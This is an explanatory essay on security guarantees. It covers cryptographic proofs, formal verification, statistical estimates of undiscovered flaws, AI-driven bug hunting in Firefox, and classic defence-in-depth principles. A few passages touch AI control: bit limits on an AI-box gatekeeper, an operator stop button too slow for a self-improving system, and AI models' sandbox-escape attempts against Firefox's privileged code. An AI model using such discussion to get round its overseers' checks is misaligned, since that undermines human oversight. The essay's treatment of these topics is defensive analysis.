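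The adversary has to guess the coin toss, rather than recover the message, because an adversary who cannot read a message might still be able to tell whether it contains the word "attack". That adversary could win the game by submitting one message with the word and one without it. The same method works for any other detail that the encryption reveals, so a scheme that passes hides every such detail, including those that nobody thought to protect. The exception is length, which encryption usually does not hide, so the game requires the two messages to be equally long.

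The game also exposes an easily missed weakness in schemes that always encrypt the same message in the same way. The adversary can ask the referee to encrypt one of its two messages beforehand, compare the results, and win every time. A secure scheme therefore has to add something random whenever it encrypts.

Nobody can test every possible adversary, so cryptographers use an argument called a *reduction*. They suppose that some program wins the game, and show how to use it in a larger program that solves a famous hard problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. If no program can solve the hard problem in the time available, no program can win the game. The defender then has to worry about one mathematical problem instead of an unlimited number of attacks.

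The strength of the guarantee depends on the reduction. Suppose the larger program solves the hard problem with probability ε/2³⁰. If no program has more than a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of solving it in the time available, ε can be at most 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. But if we can only rule out chances above 2⁻³⁰, ε could be as large as 1, so the proof guarantees nothing.

### Counting the outcomes

Defenders can also limit how much information an adversary sends. Suppose a museum asks an expert it doesn't trust which of eight paintings to buy, and the expert can answer only by pressing one of eight buttons. The answer carries at most three bits, and however clever the expert is, the museum will buy one of those eight paintings.

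More generally, k bits can form 2ᵏ different messages. If everything else about the decision-maker is fixed, each message leads to one outcome, so the adversary can choose among at most 2ᵏ outcomes. The argument does not depend on the adversary's intelligence or computing power, which makes it stronger in one way than the hidden-bit game or the Dolev–Yao model.

The bound is useful only when k, the number of bits, is small. Ten bits allow 1,024 outcomes, and a defender may be able to check them all. A gatekeeper in a two-hour AI-box game might read 20,000 characters, or 160,000 bits at 8 bits each. That allows up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, so the bound still holds but leaves far too many to check.

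The bound also limits only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. One bit can start a war if an officer has orders to fire on receiving a 1. The museum is safe from forgeries only if it has examined all eight paintings beforehand.

The expert may also be able to send more than three bits. If the staff can tell apart 1,024 moments at which the expert might press the button, and react differently to each, the timing adds ten bits and raises the number of possible outcomes from 8 to 8,192. Not pressing any button may lead to another outcome. Over ten rounds of buying, eight buttons allow 2³⁰, or about a billion, sequences of purchases. If the expert can also telephone the museum's director, the rest of the decision is no longer fixed and the bound does not apply.

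### The leak in seL4

The seL4 kernel, the small central part of an operating system, is one of the best examples of what proof can achieve. Böhme reports that its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The proof showed that the kernel kept programs from reading or changing data they had no right to. Four years later, researchers showed that an attack called Spectre could still get secrets out.

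A modern processor sometimes guesses which instructions it should carry out next, starts on them, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. But the discarded work can still change which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory. An adversary can time reads to work out which data the processor has recently used, and infer a secret from that. Timing here is a *side channel*, a physical or incidental effect that reveals information the design was meant to hide.

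The proof covered the data that programs could read and change, but not how long the processor took. Spectre therefore did not disprove any of the theorems. Böhme concludes that the kernel must also run in *constant time*, which means that its running time must not depend on secrets. To prove this, the developers would have to specify every shortcut in the processor that might depend on a secret. Blocking the shortcuts behind Spectre and Meltdown, a related attack, would cover only some of them, so the developers would again be relying on a list that may be incomplete.

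Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that no proof can avoid this kind of problem. A proof only draws out what its assumptions already contain, and only observation can show whether those assumptions fit the world. They borrow an example from the economist Milton Friedman. The formula for how far a body falls in a vacuum works well for a brick dropped through air, because air barely slows the brick, but it works badly for a feather.

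Böhme quotes the conclusion that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks. That conclusion is correct, but engineers also rely on assumptions when they calculate the strength of a bridge, and we still drive over it. Security is harder mainly because an adversary can look for a case where the assumptions fail.

### The dispute over provable security

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised cryptographers for advertising their proofs as final. According to Böhme, their examples include proofs with mistakes, assumptions that later failed and definitions of security that left out something important. They also object to idealised models. For instance, cryptographers often treat a hash function as if it gave a truly random answer for each new input, but a real hash function is a fixed program.

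They also raise the problem of algorithms that exist but that nobody can construct. A hash function accepts more inputs than it has possible outputs, so at least two inputs must have the same hash. A very short program could print such a pair, so the claim that no fast program can find one is, strictly speaking, false. Cryptographers mean that nobody knows how to write the program. But it is hard to put what people know into a theorem, and a proof about every possible program also has to cover the ones nobody could write.

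De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whom Böhme also quotes, objected to proofs about software for a different reason. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of discussing and checking it. They expected program verification to fail because nobody would do this for long proofs about programs.

A defender of provable security can accept all of Koblitz and Menezes's examples and reply that they are reasons to write better proofs. Critics can find a false assumption more easily when it is written down, as Needham and Schroeder's was. Böhme similarly expects his method of learning from each successful attack to narrow the gap between a proof and the real system. He also suggests that a systematic search for counterexamples could replace the social process.

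Computers now do much of the checking too. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model may write a nonsensical proof, but that this does little harm because a proof checker will reject it. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately, but it may still contain mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean, a widely used language for writing and checking proofs, has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages so that one version can catch another's errors.

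Machine checking answers De Millo and his colleagues fairly well, since a proof no longer needs human readers to be trustworthy. Koblitz and Menezes's complaints about definitions and models still stand, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### Testing a proved program

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes tested how far one such proof could be trusted. The program was a version of the compression software zlib that ten AI agents had written in Lean. The agents had proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged at both steps, but the agents had proved things about the compression method too.

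The blogger removed the proofs and documentation, and told Claude to look for bugs without mentioning that anyone had verified the code. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the software more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

One was in the part that reads the headers of ZIP files, which the agents had proved nothing about. The header of a 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the software would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The computer's numbers only go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves 23 bytes. The program may then read far more data into that space than fits, which is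 a buffer overflow.

Without a proof, 105 million runs with no memory error would be weak evidence that a clever adversary could not cause one. With the proof, the runs are more informative because they test its assumptions, one of which was false. The result still favours verification. kirancodes mentions an earlier study of CompCert, a partly verified compiler, in which researchers also found bugs only in the unverified parts.

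### Proofs for 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

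Claude turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test can show only that a library did not crash on the inputs it tried, while the theorem covers every input that meets its conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs cover 239 points at which other programs can call the libraries and total about 180 million lines. Nobody had to read those lines, because the program Rocq checked the proofs.

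Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed and repaired them before proving the corrected code. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with almost 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer that tried only small files would never have triggered it.

The guarantees apply to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, in a simulated version of Linux. They also cover only the properties that the theorems state. If Claude had correctly proved that Google's picture editor never crashed, the cropped parts of people's pictures would still have been in the files. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Metz likewise cautions in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate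 everything that will go wrong once people use their software.

A list of properties can therefore be incomplete, just as a list of attacks can. But a missing property tends to matter less often than a missing attack, because each property on the list blocks many attacks. Böhme traces the largest class of security flaws to memory errors and similar mistakes, so proving that software has no such mistakes is valuable even if the defender has forgotten something else.

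### When the mathematics gives way

Even a complete list of properties would not help if the mathematical problem behind a proof turned out to be easier than people thought. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on *lattice* cryptography, which protects data with grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had chosen lattices partly because they expected even quantum computers to have trouble with them. Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, *asymptotically* faster than earlier methods, which means faster once the keys are long enough.

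This may matter little in practice. If, for example, an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n² steps, the new one is faster only when n is above about 1,020. For a key of size 256, it is far too slow to use. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the actual attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which would take more atoms than the observable universe contains.

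The attack therefore hardly changes the values of t and ε for today's keys, but cryptographers have to revise their beliefs about longer keys. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both standards rely. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, a group of outside cryptographers expects improvements to the attack soon and considers the main question to be whether they could ever threaten the actual standards.

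Five days later, on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot yet tell which security proofs relied on the weakened mathematics or how much easier an attack has become.

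A reduction shows that breaking a scheme is at least about as hard as solving some problem. If someone discovers a fast way to solve the problem, the reduction is still valid, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to trust the scheme. Proofs in the Dolev–Yao model assume perfect encryption, so they also lose their value if an attacker can break the public-key encryption a protocol uses. In Lowe's repaired protocol, for example, Charlie could then open Bob's reply without Alice's help.

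NIST responded on 3 December to recent advances in AI and quantum computing. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will reconsider how much longer the older algorithms can provide enough protection. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers recommend combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an adversary would have to break both.

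Cryptographers cannot currently prove that the problems they rely on are hard. They trust these problems because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them. OpenAI and Anthropic defend their research on this ground, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But they also write that the weaknesses they found had always existed. Every earlier failure to find those weaknesses had made the systems look more trustworthy without making them any stronger.

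## Can the weaknesses not yet found be estimated?

Cryptographers trust a system more when many people have tried and failed to break it. If the attempts are random and somebody has counted the results, statisticians can estimate how much confidence a failed search justifies.

Suppose a tester runs a program on a million random inputs and sees 40 kinds of crash. Of these, 35 happened several times and 5 happened only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* puts the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of crash at about 5 in a million. More generally, if f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n trials, then

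P(the next trial shows a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n.

Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while breaking the German Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it.

It works because any of the million tests, had it come last, would have caused a new kind of crash only if no other test had caused the same kind. That is true of exactly 5 tests. If the next test resembles the others, its chance of causing a new kind of crash should be about 5 in a million.

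Algebra gives the same result. If a kind of crash has probability p, the chance that it stays hidden for n tests and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second probability by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first when p is small.

When a million tests cause no crash, f₁ is zero and the formula gives a chance of zero, which is too optimistic. The *rule of three* is safer. It sets an upper limit of 3/N on the failure rate after N clean trials, or 3 in a million here. If the failure rate were p, the chance of N clean trials would be (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N.

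Both methods estimate how often a random input will cause trouble, not how many flaws the program has. A program could have a million undiscovered flaws, each triggered by only one input in 10¹⁵. Together they would affect one input in a billion, so a million random tests would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding none.

### Insects and image files

Ecologists cannot catch every species of insect in a rain forest, so they estimate how many they have missed from the number they caught only once or twice. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing. Each input is like an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. A new kind of crash would count as a new species, so the chance of finding one is no higher than the chance of finding a new species.

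Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read pictures. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths. Of these, 447 had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the chance had fallen below 1 in a million.

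New paths had become about nine times rarer by the second reading, but a tester watching the screen might have thought they were becoming more common. AFL displays the time since it last found a new path, which was 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second.

AFL ran 124.8 million tests without crashing the library. By the rule of three, that puts the crash rate below about 2.4 in 100 million, roughly thirty times lower than the limit from the paths. The path counts remain useful because they show whether the fuzzer is still discovering much, and so whether it is worth running longer.

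Ecologists also have a formula for the total number of species. If S species have turned up so far, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is about

S + f₁² / 2f₂.

After 12 hours, AFL had taken 70 paths exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370 paths. The figures after 24 hours give an estimate of about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably about a thousand too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

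### Fuzzers that learn

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same random process. AFL breaks this assumption, because it keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further inputs by altering it. In 2018 Böhme tested the formulas on six programs and thought they worked reasonably well anyway.

Three years later, Böhme was much less confident. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied *residual risk*, the chance that more testing would reveal an error when none has appeared so far. It found that the usual formulas substantially underestimate this risk for fuzzers that learn, because such a fuzzer becomes more likely to hit a given error over time. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk that low.

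The formula can also give an estimate that is too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a large section that inputs rarely reach. After 99 tests, 4 pieces of code have run exactly once, so the formula gives 4/99, or about 0.04. The 100th test enters the rare section and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. Now 1,021 pieces have run exactly once, so the formula gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

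Lee and Böhme fix this by counting tests instead of pieces of code. Only 3 of the 100 tests ran any code that no other test ran, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth. A tester relying on the older formula would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

These corrections help with a fuzzer whose behaviour the tester can record. An adversary is a harder case because the tester has not observed how the adversary chooses inputs. In the first example, 5 in a million is a good estimate for somebody who types at random, but an attacker who has read the code and noticed a buffer overflow may succeed on the first try. Attackers can also assume that the defender has run the popular fuzzers and fixed the bugs those fuzzers found, which gives attackers a reason to try inputs that fuzzers rarely produce.

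Böhme says his estimates cover only what a particular fuzzer can do. Many fuzzers never produce a very large file or change the computer's date, so they miss flaws that appear only under those conditions, just as an ecologist's net misses insects smaller than its mesh. The tester also needs a tool that recognises failures. A tester could have had Google's picture editor crop a billion pictures without a crash, and used the rule of three to put its crash rate below 3 in a billion. Yet whenever the cropped picture needed a shorter file than the original, the saved file still contained part of the original picture.

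### When two people find the same flaw

Another way to estimate what a search has missed is to compare it with a second search. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws in a program and another finds 40, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws, there are 100 in total, and the two teams together have missed 30. If only 2 flaws were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 1,000.

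Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake, but it fails if some fish are easier to catch than others. Similarly, if two teams both find the obvious flaws, their lists will overlap heavily and the method will underestimate how many flaws remain. In the car-industry comparison of threat-modelling methods, one team found four high-priority threats and the other found the same four and four more. The formula gives a total of 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, which would mean that nothing was left to find, but it would be unwise to stop looking on that basis.

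In 2017 two studies measured how often different people discover the same flaw. They dealt partly with *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The results mattered to governments, which sometimes keep zero-days secret so their spies can use them. If other people seldom find the same flaws, keeping them secret is less dangerous to the public.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined zero-days from 2002 to 2016 for RAND, an American research institute. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had discovered 0.87 percent of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter of the exploits (working attacks based on the flaws) lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted at least a decade. Severe flaws did not come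 to light sooner than minor ones.

If outsiders had found 5.7 percent of the remaining flaws every year, they would have found about 56 percent after 14 years, not 40. One possible explanation is that they found the easy ones first. In that case, comparing two lists makes the total look too small.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws and found a higher rate than RAND did, estimating that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The two studies may have measured different kinds of flaw, because their data came from flaws reported to software makers, while RAND's came from a private stock of exploits. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, also doubted RAND's average lifetime and told Motherboard that about one year was more typical (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

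Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND data set was small and perhaps unusual. RAND also measured how often flaws became public, but critics of government secrecy worried about rival spies who find a flaw and keep it secret.

Even at the higher rate, at least 80 percent of the flaws had only one known discoverer after a year. This would be expected if software contains a great many flaws, or if people look for them in different places. Either way, a defender who repaired a flaw in 2017 had little reason to think an attacker was relying on the same one. These rates come from searches by people, and they could be much higher now that attackers and defenders can run the same AI models on the same code.

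### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser in each month of 2025. At that rate, it would have fixed about 25 in April 2026, but it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Firefox had looked like a program with few flaws left to find, because it is open to public inspection and people have tested it for more than two decades.

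Mozilla had started searching for bugs with AI models that read the code, guess where a bug might be, and write a test to check. The program itself had not suddenly become worse. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that Anthropic's Claude first found 22 security bugs, 14 of them serious. Some were logic errors of a kind that fuzzers had not found. Anthropic then gave Mozilla early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 more. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

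The bugs that the AI models found included one that had been in the code for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. A third appeared when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in 16 bits. Fuzzers had missed it for years, although the test that triggers it is very short.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can now win, and says of security flaws that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". It argues that an attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while a defender cannot put that much work into every part of the program. If a machine can find whatever an expert can find, the defender can search everywhere with far less expert work. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. It also expected no flaws beyond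 human understanding, because programmers had built Firefox in separate parts that people can reason about.

Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier on Security, 2026). One reader replied that the post had reminded them that they had not bothered to update their own copy of Firefox. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which smaller projects could not easily match. Mozilla has since moved to a faster release schedule, which should shorten the wait for repairs.

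Later searches suggest that Mozilla was too hopeful about how soon it would find everything. By May it had acknowledged that hidden bugs remained. In October, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 security fixes in a single release, with help from OpenAI's tools. In November, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more high-severity flaws. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said these were found after several generations of AI models had already helped to harden the browser.

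The drop from 180 serious flaws in April's batch to 81 in November's doesn't show that the flaws are running out, because different models found them and programmers had changed the code in between. Published totals are a poor guide too. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to publish many internally discovered memory errors under one official identifier and now gives each its own. This change alone would make Firefox look less secure.

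Mozilla could get a better estimate by running a newer model on the version of Firefox from before the April repairs. If the new model found 200 of the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found, that would suggest it finds about 74 percent of such flaws. Mozilla could then estimate the total as with the two teams. The estimate would still be too low if both models tend to overlook the same flaws.

A finite number of flaws can also be very large, and how many are apparent depends heavily on who is searching. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, while an earlier OpenAI model did so for 166 with the same testing system. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* adds that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. Someone who had used the earlier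 model to estimate how many flaws an attacker could exploit would have underestimated the number by a factor of nearly six.

GPT-6 Cyber also scored 40.3 percent for recall on a benchmark of attacks on websites, so it missed about three-fifths of what it was supposed to find. Attacking a website is a different job from reading a browser's code, so the score may have little bearing on Firefox. But it is a reason to doubt that current models find nearly everything in every setting.

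The meaning of "all" matters as well. Mozilla usually recognises a serious flaw by its symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already given up, and sensibly treats every such bug as dangerous without waiting for someone to build an attack. A browser feature that quietly kept data cropped out of a picture would show none of these symptoms. An AI model might still detect the problem, but it would first have to infer that the data should be gone. Mozilla is probably right that defenders can find far more memory errors than before, but there is much less evidence about requirements nobody has thought of.

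Mozilla warns in a footnote that programs may become too complicated for people to understand if AI does more of the development work. Their bugs could then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

### Mending the net

A defender who cannot tell how many flaws remain can still learn from each one found. Böhme advises repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, then attacking again, which he calls *vulnerability-guided hardening*. He compares a defender's tools to a fishing net. Some fish will slip through any net, and each one that does shows where the net needs mending.

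One missed flaw proves that a security tool does not work in general, but a tool can miss nothing in its trials and still miss flaws elsewhere. This reasoning draws on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who argued that scientists make progress by refuting theories, and Imre Lakatos, who argued that even mathematical theorems improve as people find counterexamples.

Repairing only the system can leave similar flaws open. Schneier on Security's *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities* reports that after Microsoft patched a flaw that hackers were using, the same group exploited a similar one in September 2019. By April 2020 attackers had used at least five flaws of the same type. The pattern is common. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* reports that 41.5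 percent of the entries belong to types that have been on a list of the 25 worst nearly every year since 2019.

The narrow repair for the Firefox table with too many rows is to check the number of rows. A defender following Böhme would also ask why years of fuzzing had missed the bug, and might make the fuzzer try values just above 65,535 wherever the code stores a count in 16 bits. This could reveal similar bugs before an attacker finds them. Because the fuzzer would then generate tests differently, the tester would have to start counting again before using the Good–Turing formula.

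The method depends on somebody finding the flaws and reporting them. Böhme recommends *bug bounties*, rewards that a company pays to people who report flaws. Bounties also help estimate how much it costs to find a flaw. If a company offers $100,000 for a serious flaw and nobody claims the money for a year, finding one probably costs more than that. Unlike a count of random tests, this estimate reflects the work of clever people who choose where to look. But it is too optimistic if criminals pay more for the same flaw, and it can quickly go out of date when a new AI model makes searching cheaper.

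Mozilla provides a good example of a general repair. Objects in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, inherit much of their behaviour from shared templates called *prototypes*. Several researchers had altered prototypes in the part of Firefox with full privileges, and so escaped from the restricted part that handles web pages. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nobody could alter them, rather than blocking these attacks one at a time. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI bug hunt, they saw that the frozen prototypes had stopped the models' many attempts at this kind of escape.

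## Which defences hold against an attack nobody foresaw?

Computer scientists have collected defences like Mozilla's frozen prototypes since people first shared computers. The classic collection is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a designer can prove that a system meets it only by showing that they anticipated every threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. They offered these as warnings rather than absolute rules.

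### Removing the dangerous part

A one-way hash protects passwords because the machine no longer stores them. A designer can sometimes remove a dangerous ability in the same way. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum (2005) asks why companies teach their staff to recognise dangerous email attachments when the mail server could take the attachments out. The mail server could delete every program and put the few acceptable types of file on a separate server, where staff log in to fetch them. It would then delete any virus emailed as a program, even one nobody had seen before.

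This does not block links in the text of a message or viruses hidden in accepted types of file. It is also less convenient for staff, and the server will occasionally delete a program that somebody needed.

Securing a large system takes a lot of extra work. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a second dialogue by Yudkowsky, the security professional says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because OpenBSD's developers could not review that much code. She expects a new kind of secure system to take at least two more years or 50 percent more time than a careless one, whichever is less. These are a fictional character's guesses, but security surely does add development time and limit features. She also thinks it is reasonable to skip the extra work for a product that stays off the internet, holds no money or valuable data,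 and cannot injure anyone.

### Listing what is allowed

An *allow-list* is a rule that forbids everything except named items. In 2005 Ranum had about 30 programs on his computer, while a typical antivirus package had a list of more than 75,000 viruses. Analysts were counting 200 to 700 new threats a month. Ranum calls keeping the longer list "enumerating badness" and recommends the shorter one instead. A computer that runs only those 30 programs will also block a virus that nobody has identified yet.

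Saltzer and Schroeder give a different reason for preferring allow-lists, which is that mistakes in them are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to put something on an allow-list, a legitimate user cannot get in and complains, so the administrator soon finds out. An omission from a block-list can let an attacker in without ordinary users noticing. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the safe default with a shop's emergency exit. People inside can use it in an emergency, but nobody can enter through it, so the shop does not need to list whom to keep out.

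Ranum advised on a banking website whose owners wanted to divert any request that looked like a known attack. He persuaded them instead to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reports that the site held up well, though this is anecdotal evidence from a single site. He used the same idea to read the logs of a firewall he wrote in 1994. After first using a filter that searched for known signs of trouble, he made one that discarded entries he knew were uninteresting and showed him the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for.

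When Ranum recommended allow-lists, executives told him that a large company could not possibly know all the programs it relies on. He asked how they could run a technology department without knowing what its technology was doing. That is a good reply, but it doesn't address the practical problem that even a complete list goes out of date whenever somebody needs a new program. If approval takes a week, people will look for ways round it. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection should be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. An allow-list therefore suits a cash machine, which does the same few things every day, better than a scientist's laptop.

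An allow-list also does not prevent misuse of what it allows. The customer who overwrote the billing records used an approved compiler, and Bybit's signers used their approved wallet software.

Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. In MIRI's dialogue, he warns against relying on an operator to watch the system and press a stop button, because the operator may be too slow. If the system has to wait for approval before it uses any new ability, its safety no longer depends on how fast it improves, though it still depends on the waiting mechanism working as intended.

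### Giving out less authority

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should have only the authority they need for their job. In their airline example, a reservation agent can book seats for passengers whose names they have, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. If the police ask a reservation agent for the list, the agent cannot print it, and the request has to go to a manager. The airline doesn't need to predict who will ask for the list or what story they will tell.

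The compiler in Hardy's story had permission to write to a whole directory, though it needed to write only to one file of statistics. With permission for that file alone, it could not have overwritten the billing records. A customer could still have tricked it into overwriting the statistics, a much smaller loss. Ranum credits a similar design for the good record of Postfix and Qmail, two mail programs divided into parts with separate permissions, so that a flaw in one part gives an attacker little power over the others.

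Least privilege also reduces the amount of checking. If only three programs can change the payroll, an investigator has three programs to examine.

The hard part is working out how much authority someone really has. Saltzer and Schroeder say that checking a file's permissions isn't enough to find out whether a user called O'Hara can read the file, because O'Hara may be able to change those permissions, or change who is allowed to change them, and so on. People also change jobs and keep their old permissions unless somebody removes them. And a strict rule can leave the only person on duty at night without the authority to fix an urgent problem.

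### Limiting the loss

The second dialogue is about a company that wants to send out drones to buy and sell goods. The security professional asks whether the drones carry only a small part of the company's cash, whether the company could afford to repay every customer for a day's losses, and whether someone checks paper receipts against the accounts every day. None of these measures stops an attack. Together they limit the damage:

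loss ≤ (most the drones can lose in a day) × (days until someone notices).

If the drones can lose at most $50,000 a day, a daily check limits the loss to about $50,000, and a monthly check to about $1.5 million. This holds for any method of theft, unless the attack can also raise the daily maximum or falsify the check. That is a good reason to use paper receipts, which an attacker cannot edit from another country.

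Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate detection with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the owner will notice. They add that computer designers rarely relied on detection, because a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the records. Detection therefore works best when the attacker cannot reach the records.

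It also works best when there is still time to undo the harm. The last unauthorised transfer from Binance went through nearly four hours after the first. If every large transfer had been held for 24 hours, and staff could have cancelled it during that time, the thieves might have stolen very little. The thieves would have to be unable to bypass the delay, and honest customers would have to wait a day for large transfers.

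Some harm cannot be undone, as with the cropped pictures that people had already shared. But the owners of a stolen secret may be able to replace it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a military plan, which becomes worthless to the enemy if its owners know about the theft and make a new one.

### Do more layers help?

Many security advisers recommend *defence in depth*, which means putting several defences one behind another. If three layers each fail against 10 percent of attacks, and they fail independently, only 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three.

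Now suppose that 2 percent of attacks defeat every layer at once, perhaps because all the layers run on the same computer. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall, so it must fail against about 8.2 percent of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all three is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about twenty times as much as before. More layers barely help:

| Layers | Attacks that get through if layers fail independently | Attacks that get through if 2% defeat every layer |
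|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

Even a hundred layers would not bring the share of attacks that succeed below 2 percent. If the share that defeat every layer through a common cause were halved to 1 percent, three layers would bring the total down to about 1.1 percent.

A defender who tests each layer separately will measure a 10 percent failure rate in both cases and will not know which column applies. To find out, the defender has to try the same attacks against all the layers together. In 1,000 attempts, about 1 should get through if the layers are independent, and about 20 if they are not. An adversary who discovers which attacks belong to the 2 percent makes matters worse, because they have no reason to use any others.

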